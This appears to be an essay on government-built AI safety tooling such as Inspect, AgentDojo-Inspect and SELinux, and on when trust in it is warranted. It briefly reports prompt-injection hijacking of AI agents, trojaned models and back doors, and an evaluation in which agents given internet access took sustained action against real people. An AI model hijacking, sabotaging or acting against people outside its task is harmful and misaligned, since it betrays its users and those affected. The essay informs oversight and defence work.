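# Government safety code in open AI: when it earns trust and when it loses it

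## What government safety code is and why its source matters

Government safety code is software, test data or a small model that a public body writes and publishes so that other people can test, restrict or secure AI systems. Testing institutes, standards agencies, government technology offices and some intelligence agencies produce it. Anyone can usually download it, read it, change it and build it into a product. A company that does so relies on the work of its own or a foreign government, and in a few cases on an agency that also hacks computers.

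### Open weights and open source

A large AI model consists of training data, code and weights. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). Developers of such models often withhold the training data and much of the code, in which case users can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

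Open-source software is easier to inspect than model weights. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and a user who has the source can build the running program from it instead of trusting the author's copy. Training produces a model's weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to extend the idea to AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires the weights, the complete code that trained and runs the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer may withhold data that it cannot share, provided it describes them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most models loosely called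 open source fall short of this and are only open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it.

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can put filters around it and repair them for every user at once. Releasing the weights publicly removes that control, because nobody can recall them, users can strip out the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Advanced open-weight models are also only several months behind the proprietary frontier, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whoever deploys one has to assemble protections that a hosted service usually includes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reported that this makes duplicated and incompatible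 tools a particular burden on developers who use open models. Free tools from a public body therefore meet a real need.

### Kinds of contribution

"Safety tooling" covers the software, test sets and small models that people use to test, restrict or secure an AI system. What a user has to take on trust varies a good deal by kind.

An evaluation framework is software that puts tasks to a model, records its answers and scores them. One example is Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). The grader, which scores the answers, may be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Most of a framework is ordinary code, so a programmer can read it.

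The tasks that a framework runs form a test set. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data the agent reads. The US AI Safety Institute wrote additional tasks for it, including some in which the hidden instructions tell the agent to extract data in bulk, and published them in early 2025 as part of its *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The institute was the AI testing centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency in the US Commerce Department. It became CAISI in June 2025 and later CAISSI.

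A safeguard classifier is a model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs one that can screen both a chatbot's prompts and its replies. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe building it from 26,207 short texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, which three commercial language models had labelled. GovTech released the classifier's weights (3.2 megabytes) and part of the training data. But a closed OpenAI model first converts every text into a list of numbers, and the choice of that model was decisive for accuracy. Users cannot inspect that step, even if they download everything GovTech published.

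Scanners look for something harmful in a file or a model. Canada's Communications Security Establishment announced the open-source release of Assemblyline, a file scanner built by its own cyber defence team, in *CSE Releases a Detection and Analysis Tool to Protect Canadian from Malware* (2017). Assemblyline runs each file through a series of analysis engines, including commercial antivirus programs, and scores how malicious the file appears, according to iTnews, in *Canadian govt spooks open source anti-malware analytics tool*. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several teams to detect hidden manipulation in trained AI models, and NIST helped test the results.

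A security patch is a change to existing software that closes a weakness or adds a protection. SELinux, a set of access controls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for the Linux operating system, began as a security patch.

Finally, a technical standard is a written specification that many programs follow. NIST develops the Federal Information Processing Standards, which are "compulsory and binding" for federal computer systems. A standard may contain no code and still set a constant that every program has to copy. If outsiders cannot check where that constant came from, it is an unexplained parameter. The same goes for a classifier's threshold or a dataset of unknown origin.

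### How code enters an open project

Every open-source project has one or more maintainers, who decide whether to accept changes. An outsider who wants to change something normally starts by making a fork, an independent copy of the project. GitHub's *Contributing to open source* explains that the contributor usually then edits the fork and submits the edits as a "pull request", which a maintainer reviews. The maintainer may ask for substantial rewriting and may still refuse the changes. Accepted changes go into the upstream version, the main one that others copy.

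Large projects add more stages of review. Linux is the best documented case, and the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the stages a patch goes through from design to long-term maintenance. The author posts the patch to a public mailing list, where other developers look for major problems. If it passes this review, the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel (networking, say, or memory management) adds it to a separate copy, and testers try it alongside other pending changes. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and is the only person who can merge changes into the main version, then accepts new material for about two weeks. Developers spend the next six to ten weeks fixing problems before release, and the author is expected to maintain the code afterwards.

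Torvalds relies on maintainers to review most changes to the Linux kernel, and they rely on maintainers below them. A typical release contains about 13,000 changes, and of the more than 9,500 in one earlier version, he picked 112 himself. Kernel developers call this arrangement a "chain of trust". Public review therefore depends partly on inspecting the code and partly on trusting the people who vouch for it, so a government contributor has to win over particular individuals.

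AgentDojo is a small example of the same mechanism. The US institute's staff forked the Zurich project, fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and added new ones, work that took several days by NIST's account. The Zurich maintainers merged most of the fixes and the bulk-extraction tasks. The institute describes another set of tasks, which gives the agent a command line, only as part of its fork.

In that case, independent academics decided what to accept. With Inspect or Assemblyline, the government body owns the project and its staff decide which outside contributions to accept, so no one independent of the state controls what goes into the code users receive. Users can read that code, and if they dislike where the project is going, they can fork it, but they then have to maintain the fork themselves.

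### Agencies with two missions

Some of the most capable government authors are dual-mandate agencies, whose job is both to protect systems and to break into them. The NSA is the leading example. According to its *Mission & Combat Support* page, it is responsible for cybersecurity and for foreign signals intelligence, meaning the interception of communications and data. It also supports operations on computer networks to give the United States and its allies a "decisive advantage". An NSA flyer from 2019 called the agency home to America's "codemakers and codebreakers". The two jobs overlap even within departments, as the NSA's cybersecurity side lists combined defensive and offensive operations among its functions.

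Suppose an analyst at such an agency finds a flaw in a program that both her own government and a hostile one use. Her protective mission gives her a reason to tell the maintainer, but her intelligence mission gives her a reason to keep quiet. The same tension arises when the agency writes code or advises on a standard, and outsiders see only the finished product. Outsiders therefore cannot infer the agency's intentions from its protective role alone, although this does not show that the agency has tampered with any given contribution.

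NIST has no intelligence mission, but the section of the U.S. Code titled *Computer standards program* requires it to consult other agencies, including an intelligence agency, the NSA, when it develops information security standards and guidelines. One stated purpose is to keep civilian standards compatible with those that protect national security systems. This is a sensible aim, and the NSA knows those systems well. The section gives the NSA no veto, and it requires NIST to let the public comment on proposals. But it does not require NIST to publish the advice it receives, so a reader of a finished standard may be unable to tell which choices began at the NSA. This worry has a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a NIST standard that turned out to contain a back door. The duty to consult applies to standards and guidelines and does not expressly extend to test software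 such as AgentDojo-Inspect.

### What people mean by trust

Someone who asks whether to trust a government tool may be asking whether the code is free of deliberate flaws, whether its authors were competent, or whether people who dislike those authors will use it. Each question requires different evidence, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

Deliberate flaws are the hardest to rule out because the people who add them have reason to disguise them. A back door is a hidden property that gives whoever knows about it access or influence that others lack. Reviewers can read the source code, rebuild the program and ask how the developers chose each constant. If they find nothing, a more thorough search gives stronger evidence that the code has no back door, but it never proves it.

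Competence is easier to test than honesty, and ordinary mistakes are common in respectable work. The Zurich researchers' test set had bugs, but nobody accuses them of sabotage. Tan and colleagues report that their classifier is weaker in Tamil, where it scores 66.6 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with 88.1 in Singlish, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With AI, it can be hard to tell a mistake from sabotage. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing account of the IARPA programme, found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses by accident, from misleading patterns in their training data. A tester who finds such a weakness may be unable to tell whether anybody put it there. The harm to the user may be the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal when deciding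 whether to accept the author's next release, because a careless author can improve, while a dishonest one will hide the next flaw better.

People's willingness to use a tool can have nothing to do with the quality of its code. Federal agencies follow a compulsory standard whether or not their engineers trust it, and a foreign ministry may turn down flawless software because of who wrote it. Adoption or refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether the code is clean.

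### Two expectations about a state author

The hopeful view is that public code from an expert body with nothing to sell should raise trust. J.J. Allaire, the lead developer of Inspect, wrote in *Case study* (2024) that it was made open source partly to build trust. He argued that independent researchers could review and validate its methods, and that contributions from many organisations would keep it from serving the narrow interests of one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it gains no economic benefit from Assemblyline, whereas most comparable software is proprietary. A company that sells models also has a commercial interest in how they score, which a public institute does not share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack access to the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. A government tool can pass on some of the benefit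 of that intelligence without disclosing it.

This case is reasonable, though parts of it come from people describing their own product. It also depends on outsiders actually doing the review that an open licence allows.

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same expertise. An agency that knows more than its reviewers can more easily hide something from them. Even a state with nothing to sell wants intelligence and influence, and the NSA's statement of purpose promises an advantage to the United States and its allies. Users elsewhere can fairly ask what the arrangement offers them, and secrecy makes that question harder to settle. Press coverage of the Assemblyline release, relayed by Slashdot, noted that the Canadian agency rarely discussed its offensive or defensive work and that the public had learned much of what it knew from documents Edward Snowden leaked. A user with a decent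 alternative loses little by staying away and avoids a risk that is hard to measure.

Defenders of government code reply that agencies often run these tools themselves. Canada was using Assemblyline to protect its own government's systems, so a deliberate weakness would have exposed them too. This is a strong reason to doubt crude sabotage, but a weaker reason to doubt a back door that only someone with a secret could use, because the agency could leave that flaw in place and still feel safe.

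Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the work outsiders can check. If they can check all of it, who wrote it should eventually matter little, and wary users should come to trust it as independent reviews accumulate. If they can't check some part, such as a constant, a dataset or a file of weights, the author's motives still matter, however many people have read the rest.

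## What governments have released for testing AI

Among government code for testing AI, Inspect, the British evaluation framework, has the best-documented outside use. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, announced the release on 10 May 2024, after Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, cleared the code for publication. Inspect's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change, redistribute or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. NIST had published Dioptra, a tool for measuring how machine-learning models hold up under attack, in 2022. That casts doubt on the claim in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) that no state-backed body had previously led work on a platform like Inspect and released it for wider use.

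Developers could also use evaluation frameworks that no government had written. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) names LM Evaluation Harness and lighteval among those that came out of grassroots open-model projects. Nobody had to use Inspect, so its adoption is more informative than adoption of a compulsory federal standard.

### One evaluation from start to finish

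An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation introduces them with a small test of whether a model can keep track of what people believe. It is based on the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room.

The dataset is a table with a prompt in one column and the correct answer, or guidance for grading, in another. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah then moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is "Where will Hannah look for the sweater?" and the target is "pantry", since she moved it herself. A question about Noah would test for a false belief, as he should still expect it to be in the bucket. Anyone who downloads the dataset can check rows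 like this by hand.

Solvers are the functions that take the prompt and produce a final answer. The example uses three in sequence. The first tells the model to reason step by step, the second sends it the prompt and collects the reply, and the third has the model criticise that reply and write a better one. A model that answers "bucket" and corrects itself on review passes this test, but would fail without the third solver. The score therefore depends on the solvers as well as the model.

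The scorer compares the final answer with the target. Here the answer is likely to be a paragraph of reasoning, so the example uses a second model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target. If the second model marks 80 of 100 answers correct, the accuracy is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), so another model that scores 0.83 is not clearly better.

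Inspect then logs the task, the model, the solvers, any errors, and the input, output and score for every question, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, Husain's (2025) notes on a talk by Inspect's lead developer, J.J. Allaire. The log may be the most useful part of the framework for a sceptic, because anyone who has it can reread each answer behind a published score and see where the grader went wrong.

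Testing an agent also requires tools and a sandbox. Husain describes an evaluation based on a "capture the flag" contest, a security exercise in which the player tries to find a hidden string. The solver gives the model a command line and a Python interpreter. Inspect runs each command the model issues and returns the output, until the model issues no more. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them away from the tester's files. Testers can also have Inspect pause for human approval before a risky action. One setting runs commands directly on the tester's file system, and Allaire warned against using it unless the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox.

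A sandbox contains an agent only as far as the tester configures it to, as the UK AI Security Institute learned from its own mistake. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

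### Who maintains the framework

Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute. He has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, and outsiders can no longer easily tell who is in charge of Inspect. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, describes Meridian as Inspect's host. But the package page for a May 2026 version, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), lists the institute as author, and the code is in a British government account on GitHub.

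The UK AI Security Institute lists itself as the author of three companion packages that connect Inspect to different kinds of sandbox. Meridian wrote another sandbox package, a charting tool, and Inspect Scout, which analyses evaluation transcripts. In October 2026 the institute released Transect, which turns an agent's long transcript into an interactive report that a reviewer can check against the original. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026) reports that the tool is built on Inspect Scout and that Meridian supported the release. The government and the nonprofit now depend on each other's code, and a user who installs the full set relies on both.

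Meridian has also taken over Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. IT Brief UK reports that the aim was to keep Petri independent of any single laboratory so that others, including public bodies, would see its findings as neutral. Anthropic evidently thought that a testing tool could be less credible if a laboratory owned it. Some users might also find a tool less credible if a government owned it, in which case Meridian's growing role could make Inspect easier for them to accept.

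Outsiders have written a good deal of the code. According to the UK AI Security Institute, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by late 2024, some of them from AI companies and other countries' safety institutes. By mid-2026 the number had passed 240. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a report to the crowdfunding site Manifund, one outside developer counted 56 accepted changes over seven months, 28 of them to Inspect itself. The changes included a way to edit scores and a way to refresh the keys that give access to commercial models, so outsiders have worked on fairly sensitive parts of the program.

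These numbers reflect contributions to the code more than checks of it, since a contributor who adds a feature has not necessarily read the rest. The pace of change also makes a thorough review difficult. The package page lists more than 200 versions between April 2024 and May 2026, roughly one every three or four days. The May 2026 version depends directly on 39 other packages. An independent audit of one version would soon be out of date, although a later reviewer could start from it and check only the changes.

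### Where the ready-made tests come from

A separate project, Inspect Evals, supplies tests that run on the framework. The institute, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, started it together, according to Manifund's *inspect evals*. Even contributors can be unsure who does what. After Declan wrote about trying out the work in *fit testing ai benchmarking*, a maintainer replied that a different team runs Inspect itself and that the institute paid Arcadia under contract to maintain the tests. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, though the package still listed the institute as its author, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

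The institute advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *About the Register*, from the Inspect Evals project itself, lists more than 120 implementations containing over 200 tasks, so the institute apparently counts some benchmarks more than once.

Most of the questions come from existing benchmarks rather than from officials. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on the project, says the maintainers look for benchmarks that researchers already cite, that come from major laboratories or academic groups, and that still challenge the best models. Volunteers in five-week cohorts then adapt the benchmarks to run on Inspect. The government mostly contributed the software for running the tests and some of the money. A user who worries about slanted questions can usually check them against the original publication.

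Adapting a test can change it, so it matters how the adapted version compares with the original. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue, *Evals*, has two entries called Frontier-CS. The Inspect Evals version contains 238 computer science problems, while the version in a Meridian package contains only the 172 algorithmic ones. Two people could therefore both report a Frontier-CS score from Inspect after running different tests. For another benchmark, RExBench, the catalogue reports a check of the adapted version against the original. On one of the two tasks, the same agent and model succeeded in all three runs of the adapted version and two of three runs of the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

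Inspect Evals used to accept new tests from anyone whose code passed review, but it has since restricted contributions in two steps. On 8 May 2026 it stopped taking code for new tests. Authors now host their own tests and submit a short file that points to them. Inspect Evals says that thorough quality checks on every submission had caused unreasonable friction, and it describes its current checks on outside entries as "fairly minimal". After the first step, anyone could still propose a fix to an existing test. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* required these contributors to test their changes and to review any AI-written code themselves before submitting it. A language model then did a first review. By late November the project accepted changes only from contributors it had approved in advance. Everyone else could report a problem and upload logs that demonstrated it.

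This means fewer people can slip a bad change into the central collection or repair one that gets in. The people who run the official catalogue may also have given a listed test very little scrutiny.

### Who uses Inspect, and why

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect in November 2024. The organisation explains in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that the decision followed a three-month trial and was not straightforward. It had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software, but it wanted to stop duplicating other evaluators' work and had found it painful to convert tests into each partner's format. METR, another independent evaluator, has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely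 central" to METR's evaluations.

Evidence about the large AI companies is less direct. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok (xAI's model) as users, but he was writing up a talk by Inspect's creator. The UK AI Security Institute reports that other government institutions, which it does not name, have adopted the framework. The US AI Safety Institute was one adopter, having adapted the AgentDojo security test to run on Inspect.

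Inspect's popularity on GitHub has grown quickly, from 596 stars and 108 forks in October 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, to 2,170 stars and 550 forks in June 2026, according to Good First Issue, a site for people looking for projects to join. But a star is little more than a bookmark, and many people never change the forks they create. Inspect's listing in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI is not much more informative, because the OECD says it neither vets nor endorses the entries, and the page showed no case studies from users.

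In 2026 the institute also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around an evaluation. It covers five layers: Evaluate (Inspect itself), Isolate (sandboxes), Connect (managing and auditing calls to AI companies' models), Run (the researchers' working platform) and Scale (hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers). The institute says it hopes other organisations will use the guide to build "their own AISI". Staff presented it in Seoul that July to a network of government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

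The playbook covers only parts of what the institute uses, and it links to public code "where it exists". Husain mentions an internal package of techniques for getting models to ignore their safety training. There are good reasons to keep that package private, but without it, an outsider who can inspect the full framework may still be unable to reproduce some of the institute's results.

All this is good evidence that evaluators use the software, but weaker evidence that they trust the British state. Apollo's published reasons for using it are saved labour and easier collaboration, and it praised features that would have taken months to build. An evaluator can choose the software for those reasons without having any opinion about the government, particularly if it runs the software on its own machines and can read the code.

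### What developers and commentators have said

Published reactions to Inspect are mostly favourable. It's FOSS, a news site for open-source users, welcomed the release. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), from a European Commission site, suggested that such tools could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It also wrongly called Inspect the first open-source AI evaluation tool. Declan had some practical concerns about working on Inspect Evals but rated it "a high contender" among the projects he might join. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) counts safety nonprofits' adoption of the institute's tools among its successes.

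They criticize the institute's position, since it has no legal power to make companies share unreleased models and relies on the companies' goodwill. The most detailed complaints about the software come from the maintainers of Inspect Evals, who wrote that their collection had grown too large for them to keep every test compatible and reliable.

None of these writers objects to Inspect because a government wrote it, and their accounts give no sign that anyone suspected a back door. The UK AI Security Institute had not hidden its links to the intelligence world. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month as Inspect, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, thanked the director of GCHQ for serving on its advisory board. Apollo adopted the framework six months later. The lack of objections is mildly encouraging, but the sample is biased. Developers who avoid Inspect because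 of who wrote it seldom publish a blog post about that choice, and the named users are nearly all British or American organisations, which have the least reason to fear GCHQ.

### Tools from other governments

In the United States, NIST built Dioptra itself and released a new version in July 2024. A user picks a model, an attack and a defence, and Dioptra measures how much the attack lowers the model's performance. That version worked only with models that users could download and run themselves, so it suited open-weight models better than commercial ones that run only on a company's servers.

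The US institute's extension of the Zurich researchers' AgentDojo exposed a weakness that the public test had missed. In findings the institute published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of attempts. The strongest new attack, which the institute developed with British colleagues, succeeded in 81%. A developer who relied on the old attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

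The Pentagon mostly pays others to write its tools. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of open-source Python packages mostly for image recognition. IBM wrote one for testing models against deliberate attacks, the software company Kitware wrote one that simulates poor conditions such as blur, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote the interface that lets the packages work together. Anyone assessing this code has to consider both the military customer and the contractor, whose interests may differ.

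Singapore released Project Moonshot in May 2024 through the AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft as members. Moonshot combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The member companies bring expertise from outside government, but some of them also sell the models that a user might want to test.

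In 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, published the code of a tool that checks AI systems against the institute's own safety guide. Qunomon, an older tool from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, tests the quality of machine-learning systems more generally.

In China, the best-known suites come from state-backed research institutes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released OpenCompass in 2023, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched FlagEval the same year. Both were built mainly to compare what models can do, with safety as one part of a much wider range of tests. A Western company considering OpenCompass, like a Chinese company considering Inspect, can read the code and run it on its own machines, but it may have reason to distrust the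 government that the code's author answers to.

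## SELinux: how Linux accepted code from the NSA

Evaluators outside government have used Inspect only since 2024, too short a time to show whether trust in government code lasts. SELinux has a much longer record. The NSA published it in December 2000, and it has been part of the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and every other program, since 2003. It stayed in the kernel after Edward Snowden's leaks badly damaged the NSA's reputation in 2013, and it now runs on Android phones.

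### How SELinux confines a program

Linux normally uses discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may read or change it. A program can do whatever the user running it can do, and a program that runs as root, the superuser, can do almost anything. SELinux adds mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs, including programs running as root, cannot override.

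SELinux mainly uses type enforcement, which the project's leader at the NSA explained to kernel developers when he announced the release (Loscocco, 2000, *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*). Each running program has a "domain" and each object, such as a file, has a "type". Policy files list what each domain may do with each type.

Suppose a web server runs in a domain called "web server", the site's pages have the type "web page", and a user named Alice keeps her tax return on the same machine in a file with the type "user file". The policy lets the web server domain read web pages but has no rule that lets it read user files. An attacker exploits a bug in the server and makes it request the tax return. Linux applies its ordinary check first, which allows the request if Alice has made the file readable by everyone or if the server runs as root. SELinux then finds no rule that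 lets the web server domain read user files, so it denies the request. The attacker still controls the server but gets an error instead of the file.

The attacker might try to start another program that has wider access. The policy also limits this by listing which programs lead into which domains and which moves between domains it allows. A rule can depend on the program a person is using. Farrow (2001), in *Linux 2.5 Kernel Developers Summit*, gives the example of a user who may change the system's password file only while running the program for changing passwords.

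SELinux limits the damage from a break-in but does not prevent one. An attacker who takes over a web server can still misuse whatever the server legitimately handles. The checks also run inside the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can get around them. The NSA acknowledges this in its FAQ, describing SELinux as "very unlikely by itself to meet any interesting definition of secure system".

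### From public release to the kernel

*Linux kernel to have NSA inside?* (Jackson, NewsForge, March 2001) traces SELinux's design to NSA studies that began in 1993. The agency's researchers first built it into experimental operating systems. Companies that sold proprietary software turned them down because they doubted customers would pay for the extra security, according to *Defense, NSA move on 'open source' software development* (Government Executive, 2003). Linux was an attractive alternative because the researchers could modify it without permission.

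The NSA released SELinux on 22 December 2000. Its press release the following month, *National Security Agency Shares Security Enhancements to LINUX* (2001), confirmed that the code was under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change it but requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. In his announcement of the release, Loscocco named three outside partners and said that Linux offered the best chance of the "widest possible review". He also admitted that the researchers had tested the code on only one kind of processor and one distribution (a packaged version of Linux). They were not yet asking Linux's developers to adopt it.

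Loscocco presented SELinux to the kernel developers in San Jose at the end of March 2001. Farrow reports that Torvalds liked the code he had seen but knew of many other security projects and did not want to choose between them. He might accept the NSA's additions if a function call could replace each block of new code, since people who did not want the security could then use a function that did nothing. Farrow thought the proposal was well received, although Loscocco told him he was disappointed not to get more support.

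Ten days after the meeting, *Linux Security Module Interface* (Cowan, 2001) invited developers to design a common interface for security projects. Cowan, who organised the work, was chief scientist of WireX, which produced its own hardened version of Linux, so he was in a sense a competitor of the NSA. His mailing list had 470 addresses by late June, according to *Kernel Security Extensions USENIX BOF Summary* (Ratliff, 2001). The group produced Linux Security Modules (LSM), a set of "hooks" in the kernel. At each hook, the kernel calls whichever security module the user has chosen and waits for its response.

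*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) lists three conditions Torvalds had set for the framework. Changing the security model should require only loading a different module. The framework should be simple and efficient and require few changes to the kernel. It should also support, as an optional module, the existing Linux code for "capabilities", which divides root's powers into separate permissions.

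None of these conditions concerns the NSA's honesty. *Linux Security Module Framework*, a companion paper by Wright, Cowan and colleagues, gives Torvalds's lack of expertise in sophisticated security policy as one reason he preferred modules. The framework let him accept security projects without deciding which was best or vouching for the people behind them.

SELinux still needed a good deal of rewriting. It originally stored its labels in an unused field of one Linux file system, so developers would have had to modify every other file system. Red Hat's *Brief Background and History of SELinux* explains that the main kernel would not have supported this, so the labels eventually moved to a standard facility for attaching extra information to files. SELinux entered the kernel in August 2003, in a test version that *NSA motives* (Gyurdiev, 2005) identifies as 2.6.0-test3.

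That was more than two and a half years after the first release. Developers spent much of that time building LSM and redesigning SELinux to fit it, so the delay is poor evidence of how hard anyone looked for a back door. Even so, one user later took the delay as a sign that kernel developers had spent three years reviewing the code.

Some of the outside developers also depended on American government money. The NSA gave NAI Labs, one of its original partners, a two-year contract worth $1.2 million (Hall, 2001, *NSA Grants $1.2 Million Contract to Continue Work*). The companion paper's footnotes show that the NSA funded Stephen Smalley of NAI Labs and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work at WireX. This funding made the developers less independent than a list of their employers suggests, though it didn't make their review worthless.

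### Why most hooks can only refuse

When a program tries to open a file, the kernel finds the file, checks for errors and applies the ordinary permissions. If any of these steps fails, the kernel returns an error without calling the security module, so the module cannot grant a request that the kernel has already denied. If they all succeed, the kernel calls the module through the LSM hook, and the request goes ahead only if the module approves it.

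This arrangement is the feature of LSM that should most reassure somebody wary of the NSA, but Wright and colleagues chose it mainly to keep their patch small. Some projects wanted modules that could grant access the kernel would deny, as well as deny access it would grant. That would have required many more hooks, because Linux made its access decisions in many places and mixed them with other checks. Moving all those decisions into a module would almost certainly have introduced security bugs.

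Capabilities are the main exception. They exist to let a program do something that ordinary permissions would forbid, without giving it all of root's powers. The kernel already checked for capabilities in more than 500 places through a single function, and LSM turned that function into a hook. A module that uses this hook can grant access that the ordinary check refused.

A more serious limit to the reassurance is that only the answers a module gives through the hooks are restricted. The module itself runs as part of the kernel, with the kernel's full powers. For example, when the 2002 version of SELinux started up, it replaced an entry in the kernel's table of system calls (the requests that programs can make of the kernel), because one of its functions needed information that LSM did not supply. This was legitimate, and its developers documented it. But hostile code in the same position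 could do far more than refuse requests, so the restriction offers little protection against a dishonest programmer, though it offers good protection against a badly written policy.

Wright and colleagues also measured how much LSM slowed the computer. Building the Linux kernel took 0.3% longer on one processor and the same time on four. A web server accepted 5–7% fewer connections per second, but only 1–2% fewer without the hooks that handle network packets. With SELinux running, the server accepted about 16% fewer connections on one processor and 21% fewer on two. In 2001, Smalley had told a Maryland user group to expect networking to slow by up to 10%, less than the tests found. These were early versions on old hardware, and the slowdown today may be quite different.

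### A setting that weakened the kernel

In 2009 it emerged that SELinux could make a system less secure. Bugs sometimes cause the kernel to use memory address zero. If an attacker's program has already put instructions there, the kernel may run them with its full powers. Linux therefore has a setting that stops ordinary programs from claiming the lowest memory addresses.

On affected Red Hat systems, the SELinux policy determined which programs this limit applied to. Red Hat's *Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) policy and the mmap_min_addr protection (CVE-2009-2695)* (2009) explains that the policy exempted "unconfined" programs, including those run by ordinary logged-in users. Turning SELinux on therefore let these users do something the kernel would otherwise have forbidden. Red Hat later added a switch to apply the limit to them, but the switch did not work.

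The public record points to an ordinary mistake. Eric Paris, an engineer at Red Hat, contributed the check and discussed it openly in *[PATCH] Protection for exploiting null dereference using mmap* (2007). He had left out a second check because it would have denied requests that the SELinux policy allowed. According to Red Hat's bug tracker, the policy was lenient to avoid breaking applications when customers upgraded. Some programs, such as Wine, which runs Windows applications, needed the low addresses.

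James Morris, one of LSM's designers, admitted the policy mistake in a comment (jamesmrh, 2009, *SELinux policy issue*). He called the check a special case because it controlled a kernel protection rather than access to a file or other resource. Corbet (2009) wrote in *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2* that the administrator's limit was "ignored" on systems with security modules. Paris disputed this in a reply (eparis, 2009, *Incorrect statements*), but agreed that the requirements differed under SELinux. On the developers' mailing list, Paris called it "foolish" that SELinux could weaken any protection.

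Morris (2009), in *mmap_min_addr and your local LSM (ok, just SELinux)*, argued that policy writers should be able to damage only their own policy. Kernel developers then changed the code so that the ordinary limit always applied and SELinux could only add to it. Red Hat had released the fix to its customers by early November 2009.

Two years passed between Paris's public explanation and the public argument over its consequences, although anyone could have read the code during that time. A saboteur who wanted such a weakness could have written much the same code and given the same plausible excuse about compatibility. The best evidence that this was a mistake comes from outside the code: Paris worked for Red Hat, the reasons for his choices were on record, and the developers most involved wanted to fix it.

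### Suspicion before and after 2013

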